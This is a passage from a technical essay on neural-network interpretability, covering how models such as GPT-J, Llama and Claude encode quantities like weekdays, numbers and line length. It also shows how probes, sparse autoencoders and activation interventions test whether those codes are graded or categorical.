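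| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A category probe succeeds at the expected boundary | The activations distinguish the two sides | Whether the code is graded or categorical |
| It succeeds equally well at arbitrary boundaries | The activations separate values along the range, with no sign of a special boundary | Whether one scale or several codes, such as digits, do this |
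| It does clearly better at the expected boundary than at others, relative to the baselines | The activations change more at that boundary | Whether meaning or written form causes the change |
| Regression scores well over the whole range but near zero within each category | The activations carry category information | Whether they carry degree in a nonlinear form |
| Regression scores well within each category, on unseen values | The activations carry within-category information | Whether it comes from a magnitude scale or from digits |
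| Regression works within categories and the expected boundary stands out | Graded and category information coexist | Whether they occupy separate directions |
| The category survives erasure of several scales and stands out at its own boundary | There is category information beyond those scales | Whether an untested scale explains it |
| The category disappears after erasure | No linearly decodable category information remains | Whether the erasure deleted a category code along with magnitude |
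| Scores are high in training and low on new values or contexts | The probe learned particular items or formats | Whether a more general code exists |
| Random labels are almost as easy to learn as real ones | The probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the property | Whether a smaller probe or description length would separate them |
| Every probe fails | These probes cannot recover the property at these layers with these prompts | Whether the network encodes it in another form |

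## Directions, curves and sparse features that carry a quantity

When a probe recovers a quantity from a network's activations on unseen inputs, the activations encode that quantity, but many forms of encoding would give the same probe score. The quantity might lie along a straight line, around a circle or along a curve through several dimensions, and later layers can use each form differently. The form also affects what an investigator sees, because sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for decomposing activations, tend to split a smooth scale into pieces that look like categories.

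### From a good probe to a shape

Researchers can examine how a network encodes a quantity by placing each value in many sentences, averaging the activation vectors for each value, and applying principal component analysis to the averages. If the code is a single direction, the averages lie on a straight line and the first component explains nearly all the variance. If explaining the variance takes several components, either the code is curved or something else changes along with the quantity, such as the number of digits.

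A linear probe cannot distinguish a quantity represented along a straight line from one represented along a curve. On a spiral staircase, height rises with every step, so a probe that measures only height predicts the step number perfectly but misses the turning. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. A linear probe predicted the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985, yet six principal components were needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance in the model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150.

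The simplest way to represent a quantity is along a single direction, and GPT-J, an older language model, does roughly this for small numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that the first principal component of its activations for the numbers 0 to 99 rises almost linearly. For 0 to 360, however, the first component jumps at 100. Each of these numbers is a single token in GPT-J, so the number of tokens cannot explain the jump, just as it could not explain the extra distance at 100 in Llama.

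### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for codes that need more than one direction. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction d is a feature, and its activation strength z is zero or positive. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input.

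Engels and colleagues grouped features that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, one group arranged the days of the week on a circle in calendar order, and others did the same for months and for the years of the twentieth century. They don't count a feature as genuinely two-dimensional if a rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or if its parts are never active together, like breeds of dog. When they scored 1,000 groups on approximate versions of these criteria, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

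Some models use these circles to answer questions about days. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. When Engels and colleagues overwrote the circular part of an early layer's vector with the point for another day and set the rest to its average, the answers shifted almost as much as when they replaced the whole vector. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

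The points on the weekday circle sat in seven clusters. If the circle represents a continuous quantity, Monday evening should fall between Monday and Tuesday, so Engels and colleagues tested Mistral with phrases such as "very late on Monday". The activations moved slightly towards the next day, and "very early" moved them towards the previous one. The researchers took this as evidence that the circle can represent intermediate times.

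Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts but reached a different conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, they combined each day with 22 clock times. The clock time turned the activation by at most 6.3 degrees round the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", turned it by similar amounts. Of the variation between clock times, 99.8 per cent lay outside the plane of the circle.

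They then changed the activations while Llama predicted when a train would leave on Wednesday. Moving the activation at "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by about a minute. Moving it the same distance outside the circle's plane, in the direction that separates "late" from "early", changed the predicted time by one to two hours. So Llama has a graded code for time of day that lies outside the plane of the weekday circle.

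When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations still stayed close to the angle of one of the two days. They moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentences became less committed to one day. When the two days were equally likely, the activations were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than in fully committed sentences. The angle is therefore close to categorical, while the distance from the centre is graded. Engels and colleagues had also noticed that their features varied in what they called intensity, which made the shape more like a cone than a circle.

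In natural text, variation in context can make separate clusters look continuous. Gupta and colleagues found that, in 16-token excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart, so the clusters largely ran together. They then put each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted that excerpt's average activation across the days. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared. Most of what had seemed to fill the gaps between days came from context, which shifted the activations for all seven days together.

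Their other test measured how much small changes at different points of the circle affect later layers. When they moved a layer 2 activation around the circle at a steady speed, the later activations changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, much as the steep thermometer unit does near 22 degrees. This evidence is less direct, because it assumes that a network reacts least to changes around states it normally produces. The logits of the weekday words also contributed to the pattern, although it remained when they were removed. Weekdays are also discrete themselves, so a circle of hues might still turn out to be continuous.

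### Numbers on a helix

A circle alone cannot represent an open-ended scale, because it eventually returns to its starting point. Adding a straight direction turns it into a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a version with several circles to the activations for a number a:

h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with one cosine and one sine for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark decomposed GPT-J's activations into waves and found that the periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They also included 100, partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Their representation of a number has a straight part and a circle for each period, and a matrix C, which they found by regression, assigns each term a direction in the activations. The numbers 3 and 13 fall on the same point of the circle with period 10, but they differ on the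 straight part and on the circle with period 100.

To test whether the fit captures what the model uses, they ran GPT-J on a sum such as 20 + 7 and replaced the activation at the first number with the fit's value for another number, such as 35. They then measured how much the logit of the new correct answer, 42, rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, for addition and for multiplying by 1.5.

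| What replaced the activation | Addition | Multiplication by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The actual activation for the new number | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Its first nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| The circles without the straight part | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.84 |

The polynomial is the most informative comparison. It can follow a slow trend from 0 to 99 but cannot rise and fall ten times, so it captures a number's rough size but not its last digit. On addition it achieves 37 per cent of the full effect, against 86 per cent for the helix. On multiplication it does almost as well as the helix, and the principal components beat both. GPT-J seems to rely on the digit-like waves for addition and on something the helix does not fully describe for multiplication.

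A flexible formula might fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix to the numbers in scrambled order, and this helix had no causal effect. The original helix also predicted the positions of numbers left out of the fitting, which is better evidence for a continuous shape than a close match to the numbers used to fit it.

### Counting characters in a line

The character-counting study follows a graded quantity from the first layers to the model's output. Much plain text, such as old emails and court rulings, starts a new line whenever the next word would push the current line past a fixed width. Predicting these line breaks requires the current line's length, the maximum line length and the next word's length. The model receives only token numbers, which do not show how many characters each token has.

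In the study's main example, the lines are about 50 characters wide and the last one has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, so Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break. A shorter word, such as "tin", would fit. Gurnee and colleagues also rewrapped ordinary prose at 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability.

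A search of a dictionary of 10 million features found ten whose average strength varied smoothly with the character count. Each feature's strength rises and then falls over a range of counts. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Features for longer counts cover wider ranges. At most counts, two or three features are active, and their relative strengths indicate the count.

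In the six-dimensional space that holds most of the variance, the average activations for the 150 counts form a twisting curve. The ten features lie at intervals along it. A reconstruction using only these features followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from other positions. In the first layer, several heads each make a rough estimate of the count. One of them attends only to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens and adjusts its estimate if they are unusually long or short. Each head's output lies nearly along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers predicted it with an R² of 0.97.

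### Comparing the count with the line width

The activations at line breaks trace a second curve, which represents the width of the line that just ended. The model therefore has to compare a count at the current position with a width at an earlier one. An attention head does this by multiplying each activation by a learned matrix and taking the dot product of the results as a score. The head copies more from earlier positions with higher scores.

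A single circle is enough to show the principle. Place the current count i and the line width k at angles proportional to their values, and let the head's matrices turn the count forward by the equivalent of ε characters:

score = cos(ω(i + ε − k))

The constant ω converts characters into angles. The score is highest when k − i = ε, meaning exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line's width. If both quantities were represented along a single direction, the score would be proportional to i·k, so it would keep growing with either number and would not peak at a particular distance from the end of the line.

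Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Multiplying them by a boundary head's matrices raises the similarity to close to 1 for pairs where the width is slightly larger than the count.

One such head is not enough because its output is similar when 5 or 17 characters remain. Other heads have different offsets and vary most over other ranges, so the heads' combined output distinguishes values that a single head's output does not. Most of this combined output lies on a two-dimensional curve for the number of characters remaining. Late in the network, this number and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks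 with an accuracy score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results don't establish whether any state in this circuit also serves as a label for the count.

Interventions gave further evidence that the model uses these codes. Removing the six-dimensional count code from an early layer harmed predictions mainly where the text had a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also distorted the count by changing the input. Some counting heads treat the characters "@@" as the start of a line, because "@@" has that role in listings of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a line break.

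### Why a curve can resolve more than a line

Suppose a model has to represent the counts from 1 to 150 with vectors whose length never exceeds 1. On a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 2/149 apart. A circle has a longer path, and a path that winds through more dimensions is longer still. One such path combines three waves:

point(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3, with θ = 2π · count / 150

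| Code | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Three waves | 6 | 0.090 |

With the same amount of noise, neighbouring counts are almost seven times as easy to tell apart on the winding path as on the line. The line would have to be almost seven times as long to match this, which would be of limited use in a transformer because each layer normalises the residual stream to a standard size before using it. The circle and the winding path are closed, so 150 is next to 1, but an open curve would avoid that with little loss. Using 150 perpendicular directions would separate every count perfectly but take up far too much of the available space.

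Winding has a side effect. For two counts on the path with three waves, separated by an angle θ, the cosine similarity is:

similarity = (cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ) / 3

The similarity between the representations of two character counts is 1 when the counts are identical, falls to 0 when they are about 19 characters apart and to −0.44 at about 31, then rises slightly above 0 at about 53. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of alternation, which they call ringing, in the average activations, the probe directions and the feature directions. They showed that it arises when many vectors, each meant to resemble only its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions. A renewed rise in similarity between distant values is therefore not enough to conclude that the network groups them together.

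The accuracy figures do not show that Haiku gains much precision from the extra dimensions. Logistic probes trained to choose among all 150 counts were off by about 5 characters, and the linear probe's R² of 0.985 implies a typical error of probably 4 or 5. The boundary heads are better evidence that the curve matters, because they could not make their comparison with a single direction.

### How a dictionary cuts a scale into pieces

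The sparse autoencoder splits one smooth count into ten features because its training penalises having several features active at once. A few features could span the whole curve, but several would then have to be active for nearly every input. Training therefore favours many features that each cover a short stretch.

A toy code for temperature shows how this can look like a set of categories. Let temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees Celsius run round half a circle at a constant rate, 4.5 degrees of angle for each degree of temperature. Suppose that the dictionary has five features, centred on 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. As in a real sparse autoencoder, each feature takes a dot product with the activation, subtracts a threshold and sets negative results to zero:

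z = 2 · max(0, cos(angle from the feature's centre) − 0.5)

| Temperature | Feature at 10 | Feature at 20 | Feature at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 22 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 28 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. Here they would probably call the feature at 20 degrees "mild weather" and the one at 30 "hot weather", and anyone who recorded only the strongest feature would see a sudden switch at 25. But the activation vector moves the same distance for every degree, so the categories come from the dictionary and how researchers read it.

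Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied when this happens. They distinguished two clean solutions. In capture, the same small group of features is active all along a curve, and the strengths of those features trace the curve's shape. In tiling, each feature covers its own region. They built artificial activations from known curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions and trained dictionaries of 512 features on them. Capture worked best when about four features could be active at a time. With fewer, unrelated curves had to share features. With many more, redundant features were active at every point and each became less specific. Dictionaries trained on activations from real language models produced a fragmented mixture of the two solutions.

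This makes groups of features more informative than single features, but the groups can be hard to find. Engels and colleagues group features by direction, but features at opposite ends of a curve may point in quite different directions, so this method can miss that they belong together. Bhalla and colleagues also looked at which features are active on the same inputs. Two features that cover distant parts of a curve are almost never active together, and such rare co-activation can reveal a shared quantity just as frequent co-activation can. On the artificial data, this approach recovered the original curves and surfaces without using their labels.

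### Telling a tiled scale from real categories

The first plot should show each feature's strength against the known quantity, using inputs that vary the quantity in small steps. Features that tile a scale give overlapping hills, whereas a feature for a category should give a flat plateau with steep sides. The plot should show individual inputs as well as averages. If a feature switches fully on at 40 characters in some texts and at 50 in others, its average will rise smoothly even though the feature never takes an intermediate value.

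This plot can reveal features that an investigator would otherwise dismiss. Gurnee and colleagues at first saw dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They could see how the features differed only when they used synthetic text with known character counts.

The directions of the features should also follow the order of the quantity, with neighbours most similar and perhaps some ringing further away. Character-count features are ordered this way, but so are the days of the week, so the ordering is not enough to show that anything lies between the ordered points. To show that, an investigator has to find natural inputs with intermediate values and check that their activations fall between the others.

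Moving activations along the curve is another way to test for a continuous code, if it is done early enough in the network. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations between the averages for different temperatures, and the probabilities of the words it used to describe the weather changed smoothly. This fits a continuous code, but Gupta and colleagues found that the result can depend on the layer. On the weekday circle, moving activations steadily in layer 28 changed the output fairly smoothly, while the same kind of movement in layer 2 produced steps. Near the output, an interpolated activation converts almost directly into interpolated logits, regardless of how earlier layers would have processed it.

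Features that reappear in dictionaries of different sizes can still be pieces of a continuous scale. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found that the character-count features covered much the same ranges in each, although a larger dictionary might be expected to divide the scale more finely if the divisions are arbitrary. Some features did split in another way. Of three features for roughly the same range of counts, one was active at every line width, another mainly in wide lines and the third mainly near the end of a line.

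### Does activation strength carry meaning?

If features stood for categories, knowing which ones are active might be enough. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested a version of this idea by training dictionaries whose features could only be on or off. They did so because many ordinary features make sense only when they are strongly active. For example, one feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, was strongly active in Python comments but weakly active in all sorts of other text.

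The binary version starts from a standard design that keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the others to zero. It then replaces every remaining positive strength with 1. This step has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a sigmoid instead. Most of the comparisons used skip-transcoders, which predict the output of a feed-forward block from its input, using sparse features plus a linear shortcut.

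To score each feature's interpretability, Quirke and colleagues had a language model write a description of the feature from examples of text that activated it. They then gave the model 100 further passages, half of which activated the feature, and had it use the description to judge which ones did. They scored these judgements with F1, which combines the share of positive answers that were right with the share of activating passages that the model found.

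Averaged over features, the binary dictionaries scored at least as well as the ordinary ones at every layer and every k tested. But they reconstructed less of the activations, and putting their output back into the language model harmed its predictions more. Both effects would probably have been larger without the shortcut, which lets graded information bypass the features.

When features were weighted by how often they were active, the binary dictionaries' gain in interpretability disappeared and the ordinary dictionaries scored slightly better. Suppose, for illustration, that 999 features are each active on 0.1 per cent of tokens and score 0.9, while one is active on half of all tokens and scores 0.4. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.73. The binary dictionaries did contain frequent features that were hard to interpret. In one layer, the most frequent was active on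 more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, whereas no feature in the ordinary dictionary was active on more than 10 per cent.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information normally held in weak activations had moved into these frequent features, and they do not recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes. The results were more favourable when classifiers had to recognise concepts from a few features. They report that binary dictionaries did worse on this task before extra fine-tuning and better after it, but their table shows binary dictionaries ahead in three of four layers both before and after.

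A binary feature for searching received a perfect interpretability score even though it was inactive on some uses of the word "search", because the test contrasted active passages with random ones rather than similar ones. The study covered features in general, so it does not show how well binary features would represent a known quantity.

Features that are only on or off would probably represent a tiled scale poorly. Ten features that each switch on once and off once create at most 20 boundaries, which divide the scale into at most 21 stretches. Over 150 characters, a stretch would average at least 7 characters, and the same features would be on for every count within it. Graded strengths can distinguish positions between these boundaries.

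The strength of a single tiling feature measures how close the quantity is to the feature's centre, not the quantity itself. In the toy code, the feature at 20 degrees has a strength of 0.62 at both 12 and 28 degrees, and only the neighbouring features distinguish the two temperatures. Strength may also reflect confidence. Gurnee and colleagues read the character count from the position along the curve and treat the length of the vector as the model's confidence in that count. They did not study how the model handles uncertainty about the count, but the weekday activations shrink towards the centre in uncommitted sentences, which is consistent with this interpretation.

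### Quantities that no single feature can carry

Some quantities need several features even in a perfect dictionary. Consider a feature just before the output, where its strength a adds to each word's logit in fixed proportion. With everything else held constant, the probabilities of two words are related by:

ln(p(pleasant) / p(unpleasant)) = a · (l₁ − l₂) + c

Here l₁ and l₂ are the feature's effects on the two words, and c comes from the rest of the activation. The right-hand side is linear in a. If a rises with temperature, the probability of "pleasant" relative to "unpleasant" can only keep rising or keep falling as it gets warmer. In real weather reports, this relative probability presumably rises up to about 20 degrees and then falls, which one feature cannot reproduce.

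A model could have a feature that peaks at 20 degrees, but that feature would not correspond one-to-one with temperature, since 12 and 28 degrees could give it the same strength. The model could also use several features at once. On the half circle of the toy code, the coordinate sin(angle) rises until 20 degrees and then falls, so a linear readout of it peaks at 20 degrees, while the other coordinate still separates 12 degrees from 28. A linear readout of a single temperature scale could not peak in the middle of the range.

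The restriction does not affect every set of words. A single feature can handle "cold", "mild" and "hot", because the logit of each warmer word can rise steadily relative to that of the cooler one as temperature increases. The restriction also applies only where a feature's effect on the logits is close to linear. A feature in an earlier layer can represent temperature on a single scale, and later feed-forward blocks can convert it into a peaked response. Near the output, however, a dictionary may contain several features that each fit part of the response to temperature and are hard to interpret on their own.

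## Intervening to see which kind of information the network uses

Probes, distances and feature plots show what information an investigator can extract from a network's activations, but later layers may use much less of it. To find out what those layers use, the investigator has to intervene by changing the activations during a run and checking what happens downstream.

### Information that no later layer reads

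A layer's weights determine which differences between activation vectors affect its output. Suppose a vector has two entries and the next layer computes only their sum. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) then have the same effect on everything that follows, although a probe can tell them apart by subtracting one entry from the other. A vector with thousands of entries can vary in many directions that later layers don't use. There is little training pressure to remove information in these directions unless it interferes with the task, so information from an early layer can stay in the residual stream to the end without affecting the output.

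If two directions in a network both vary with temperature but later layers use only one, a probe may find the other, or a mixture of the two. A network may also use a representation for some purposes but not for the one an investigator has in mind. This may be why GPT-2 answers questions about days so badly even though it represents the weekdays in a circle.

### Copying a value from one run into another

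In an interchange intervention, the investigator records the network's activations on a source input, then runs the network on a target input, replaces some of its activations with the recorded ones and lets the computation continue. If the replaced activations carry the variable being studied, the output should be what the network would have produced for the target input had that variable taken its value from the source.

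The choice of source and target runs determines whether the test can separate degree from category. Suppose a network reads a temperature and sets the speed of a fan, and the boundary for "hot" lies between 21 and 23 degrees. Copying a state from a run at 21 degrees into a run at 23 changes both the degree and the category, so an effect on the fan is consistent with either kind of code. Copying from a run at 34 into a run at 25 changes only the degree, because both temperatures are "hot". If the fan speeds up, the network uses within-category information.

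A test for a separate category code has to change the category without changing the temperature. For example, an investigator can copy only the activity thought to encode "cold" from a run at 19 degrees into a run at 34. If the network then treats 34 degrees as cold, later computation uses the category code. If it still treats 34 degrees as hot, later computation may use the temperature itself, or another copy of the category that the intervention missed.

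Both tests require knowing which part of the state to copy, and a network rarely stores a variable in a single entry of its own. Suppose a network stores a count and a phase in two entries, one equal to count + phase and the other to count − phase. A target with count 3 and phase 1 has the state (4, 2), and a source with count 8 and phase −1 has the state (7, 9). Transferring only the source's count to the target should give count 8 and phase 1, which is the state (9, 7). Copying only the first entry instead gives (7, 2), which corresponds to a count of 4.5 and a phase of 2.5, values that occur in neither run.

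Distributed alignment search looks for coordinates in which the variables do separate. It learns a rotation Q, makes the swap in the rotated coordinates and rotates back:

h(new) = Q⁻¹[(I − D)·Q·h(target) + D·Q·h(source)]

I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates assigned to the variable and zeros elsewhere. The investigator first writes a simple program that might describe the network's solution. The program predicts how the output will change after each swap. Training then adjusts Q, but not the network's weights, so that the network's outputs match those predictions as often as possible.

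### Networks that count

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) applied this method to small networks that had to match quantities, in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. Each sequence contains between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens followed by a trigger token, after which the network must produce the same number of response tokens, then an end token. No token stands for a number. The networks learned only by predicting the next token, and four quantities (4, 9, 14 and 17) never appeared in training. The multi-object version of the task has three kinds of demonstration token and a separate response token, while the same-object version uses a single token for both demonstration and response.

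Most of the analysis concerns GRUs and LSTMs, two kinds of recurrent network that read one token at a time and store all information about earlier tokens in a single hidden state. One candidate program has a count that rises during the demonstration and falls during the response, and a phase variable that records which phase is under way. Suppose a network has three responses left to give and the investigator copies in a count of 8 from another sequence. Under this program, the network should then give eight more responses and then the end token. Grant and colleagues counted a trial as correct only if every token that the program determines was right, so a trial failed if the network stopped one response early.

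In the multi-object networks, this program fitted better than one that counts demonstrations and responses separately. A plot of a GRU's two main directions of variation is also consistent with this program. The state moves step by step along a line during the demonstration, jumps sideways at the trigger and returns along a parallel line. The hidden state therefore holds both a quantity that changes in steps along a scale and a phase that switches at the trigger.

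Looking only at single neurons would have been misleading. In an LSTM with 20 entries, two neurons visibly followed the count, but when Grant and colleagues copied both neurons' values from one run to another, the output matched the program in only 39.9 per cent of trials. The errors had no consistent pattern, such as always being off by one.

In the result most relevant to graded codes, from a GRU with 128 entries, accuracy after the swaps fell fairly smoothly as the counts grew and as the difference between the source's count and the target's count grew, even though the task is entirely discrete. People show similar size and distance effects in many number tasks. If the count worked like a variable in a computer program, the swaps should fail equally often whatever the numbers. Grant and colleagues call the count "symbol-like" or graded, because the network uses it as a variable but its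 reliability depends on magnitude.

The decline could also be due to uneven training. A sequence of 20 objects passes through every smaller count, but a shorter one doesn't reach the larger counts, so both the networks and the rotation Q were trained on small counts more often. Grant and colleagues point this out but do not test it. This imbalance could also explain part of the distance effect, because if two counts differ by 15, at least one must be 15 or more. Training on an equal number of examples of each count would help separate the explanations.

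The test also becomes less specific if the mapping is too flexible. Rotations worked poorly for the same-object GRUs. Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear mapping of a certain form, which can separate variables whose directions are not perpendicular. Accuracy rose above 95 per cent for both the program that keeps a single count and the program that keeps two. The single count is the difference between the other two, and a linear mapping can compute a difference. The result shows that an investigator can control these networks through a count, but it does not show that the networks compute with one. Some other programs reached only 72.2 and 89.4 per cent, so the linear mapping cannot make every program fit.

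A swap can also fail because the investigator changed the wrong position. In two-layer transformers without explicit information about token positions, the state at the latest token holds no running count. These models recompute the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so replacing the state at one position does not change how many responses they give.

### Increasing the dose

An interchange swaps one value for another. A dose-response test instead adds increasing multiples m of a direction d to the activation h, giving h + m·d, and records how the output changes. With a graded code the output should change steadily as m increases, while with a category boundary it should change little until the activation crosses the boundary. The softmax complicates this because it can produce a threshold in the output even when everything before it changes in proportion to m.

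The table compares two invented networks that must answer "hot" or "cold". In one, each unit of dose raises the logit of "hot" relative to "cold" by 2. In the other, an earlier layer has already made the decision.

| Dose | Logit difference, proportional network | Probability of "hot" | Logit difference, switching network | Probability of "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.01 | −5.0 | 0.01 |
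| 1 | −3 | 0.05 | −4.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.27 | −4.8 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 4.8 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.95 | 4.9 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.99 |

If each network prints its most probable word, both switch from "cold" to "hot" between doses 2 and 3. Their probabilities differ, but both follow S-shaped curves that would be hard to tell apart with coarser doses or a steeper effect. The logit differences clearly distinguish the two networks.

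A real language model behaves much like the proportional network. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, some of which suited a persona such as a psychopath. They varied the number of examples of the persona's answers in the prompt, up to 128, and the strength m of a steering vector, a direction that makes the persona more likely. Their model of the result is a sum:

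log odds of the persona's answer = starting value + k·m + evidence from the examples

The constant k sets how strongly the vector acts. A sigmoid turns the log odds into a probability, so a small increase in m can change behaviour suddenly if the log odds are already near zero. Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 at strengths held out from the fitting. Bigelow and colleagues describe the log odds as the model's belief in a concept, but the fit is to the model's outputs. It shows that behaviour can shift suddenly without an internal switch.

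Logit differences undo the softmax, but they compare only the words the investigator chose. The investigator can detect any change by measuring how far the residual stream has moved at a late layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, changed activations at layer 2 of several models and measured the distance between the changed and unchanged runs at the second-to-last layer. They avoided the last layer because it behaves atypically.

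The dose needs care as well. Because each layer normalises the residual stream, adding more and more of d has less and less effect. If h has length 1 and d is perpendicular to it, the share of d in the normalised vector is m/√(1 + m²), which is 0.71 at a dose of 1, 0.95 at 3 and 0.995 at 10. The response would level off even if every layer were linear. The length of the stream also changes with depth, one of the difficulties with comparing layers in Cacioli's causal test at the digit boundary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore rotate the activation towards d and keep its length fixed:

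h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · |h| · d⊥/|d⊥|

Here α is the angle of rotation, which measures the strength of the intervention, and d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to h.

Even with both problems under control, small rotations have little effect on the late layers, and the effect then rises suddenly as the rotations get larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the initial flat stretch a plateau and suspect that the network is correcting errors, which theory predicts for networks that compute with more features than they have dimensions. In that case, directions that stand for features should end the plateau sooner than mixtures of them. They compared directions for concepts such as wealth and gender with mixtures of two such directions, and described the response to a change v by a formula in which each direction f contributes w·|f·v|ᵖ, where w is the network's sensitivity to that direction.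 With p = 2, an even mixture of two directions with equal w has the same effect as either one alone. Across six models, p was about 2.3 for the concept directions and about 2 for random ones.

This is evidence that the concept directions are special, but the effect is small. With p = 2.3, the sine of the angle at which the plateau breaks is about 5 per cent larger for an even mixture than for a single direction.

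The plateau is mainly a source of false positives for an investigator looking for categories, because a network's general resistance to small changes can also produce a flat stretch followed by a jump. Testing different starting points can help distinguish a category boundary from this resistance. If the boundary lies at 22 degrees and one unit of dose adds one degree, an activation that starts at 21 degrees should cross after 1 unit, and one that starts at 12 degrees should cross after 10. If the network only resists small changes, the flat stretch should be about as long from either starting point.

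### Blending two inputs

A third test starts from two real inputs, A and B, and moves gradually from one to the other. The investigator needs a measure of how far each layer's activation h has moved. The projection share does this:

s = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

Here h_A and h_B are the activations that the unmixed inputs produce at the same layer and position. The share s is 0 at h_B and 1 at h_A. If a layer passes the mixture on unchanged, s equals the proportion of A in the input. If the layer represents the mixture as just one of the inputs, s stays near 0 or 1.

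The share measures only how far an activation lies along the line from h_B to h_A, not its distance from that line. With h_B = (0, 0) and h_A = (4, 0), the activation (1, 3) has a share of 0.25 even though it lies 3 units from the line. An activation can therefore have a share near 0 without resembling B, so the distance from the line is worth reporting too.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, mainly on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries. They did this at the input embedding, the vector that represents a token before the first layer:

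mixed embedding = (1 − α)·e_B + α·e_A

The study used 16 pairs of country names, each name a single token, and 40 sentences. For each combination of pair and sentence, it raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the activation at the mixed token's position at every layer. It gives layer numbers as percentages of the model's depth.

In early layers, the share rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to α. From about 38 per cent of the depth, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at some value of α. The researchers measured this abruptness by how much α had to increase for the share to go from 0.1 to 0.9. The required increase fell steeply between about 21 and 42 per cent of the depth, so the switch develops over about a fifth of the network rather than at one layer. The output softmax cannot be causing the abrupt switch, because the measurements come from layers well before it.

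### Why single trials matter

Averaging over trials could have hidden this result, just as it can make a feature that switches on abruptly look gradual. For example, if five sentences each switch abruptly from B to A, but at different proportions of A (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7), their average would look like a gradual change.

| Proportion of A in the input | Shares in the five switching trials | Their average | Share in every trial of a gradual network |
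|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.35 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
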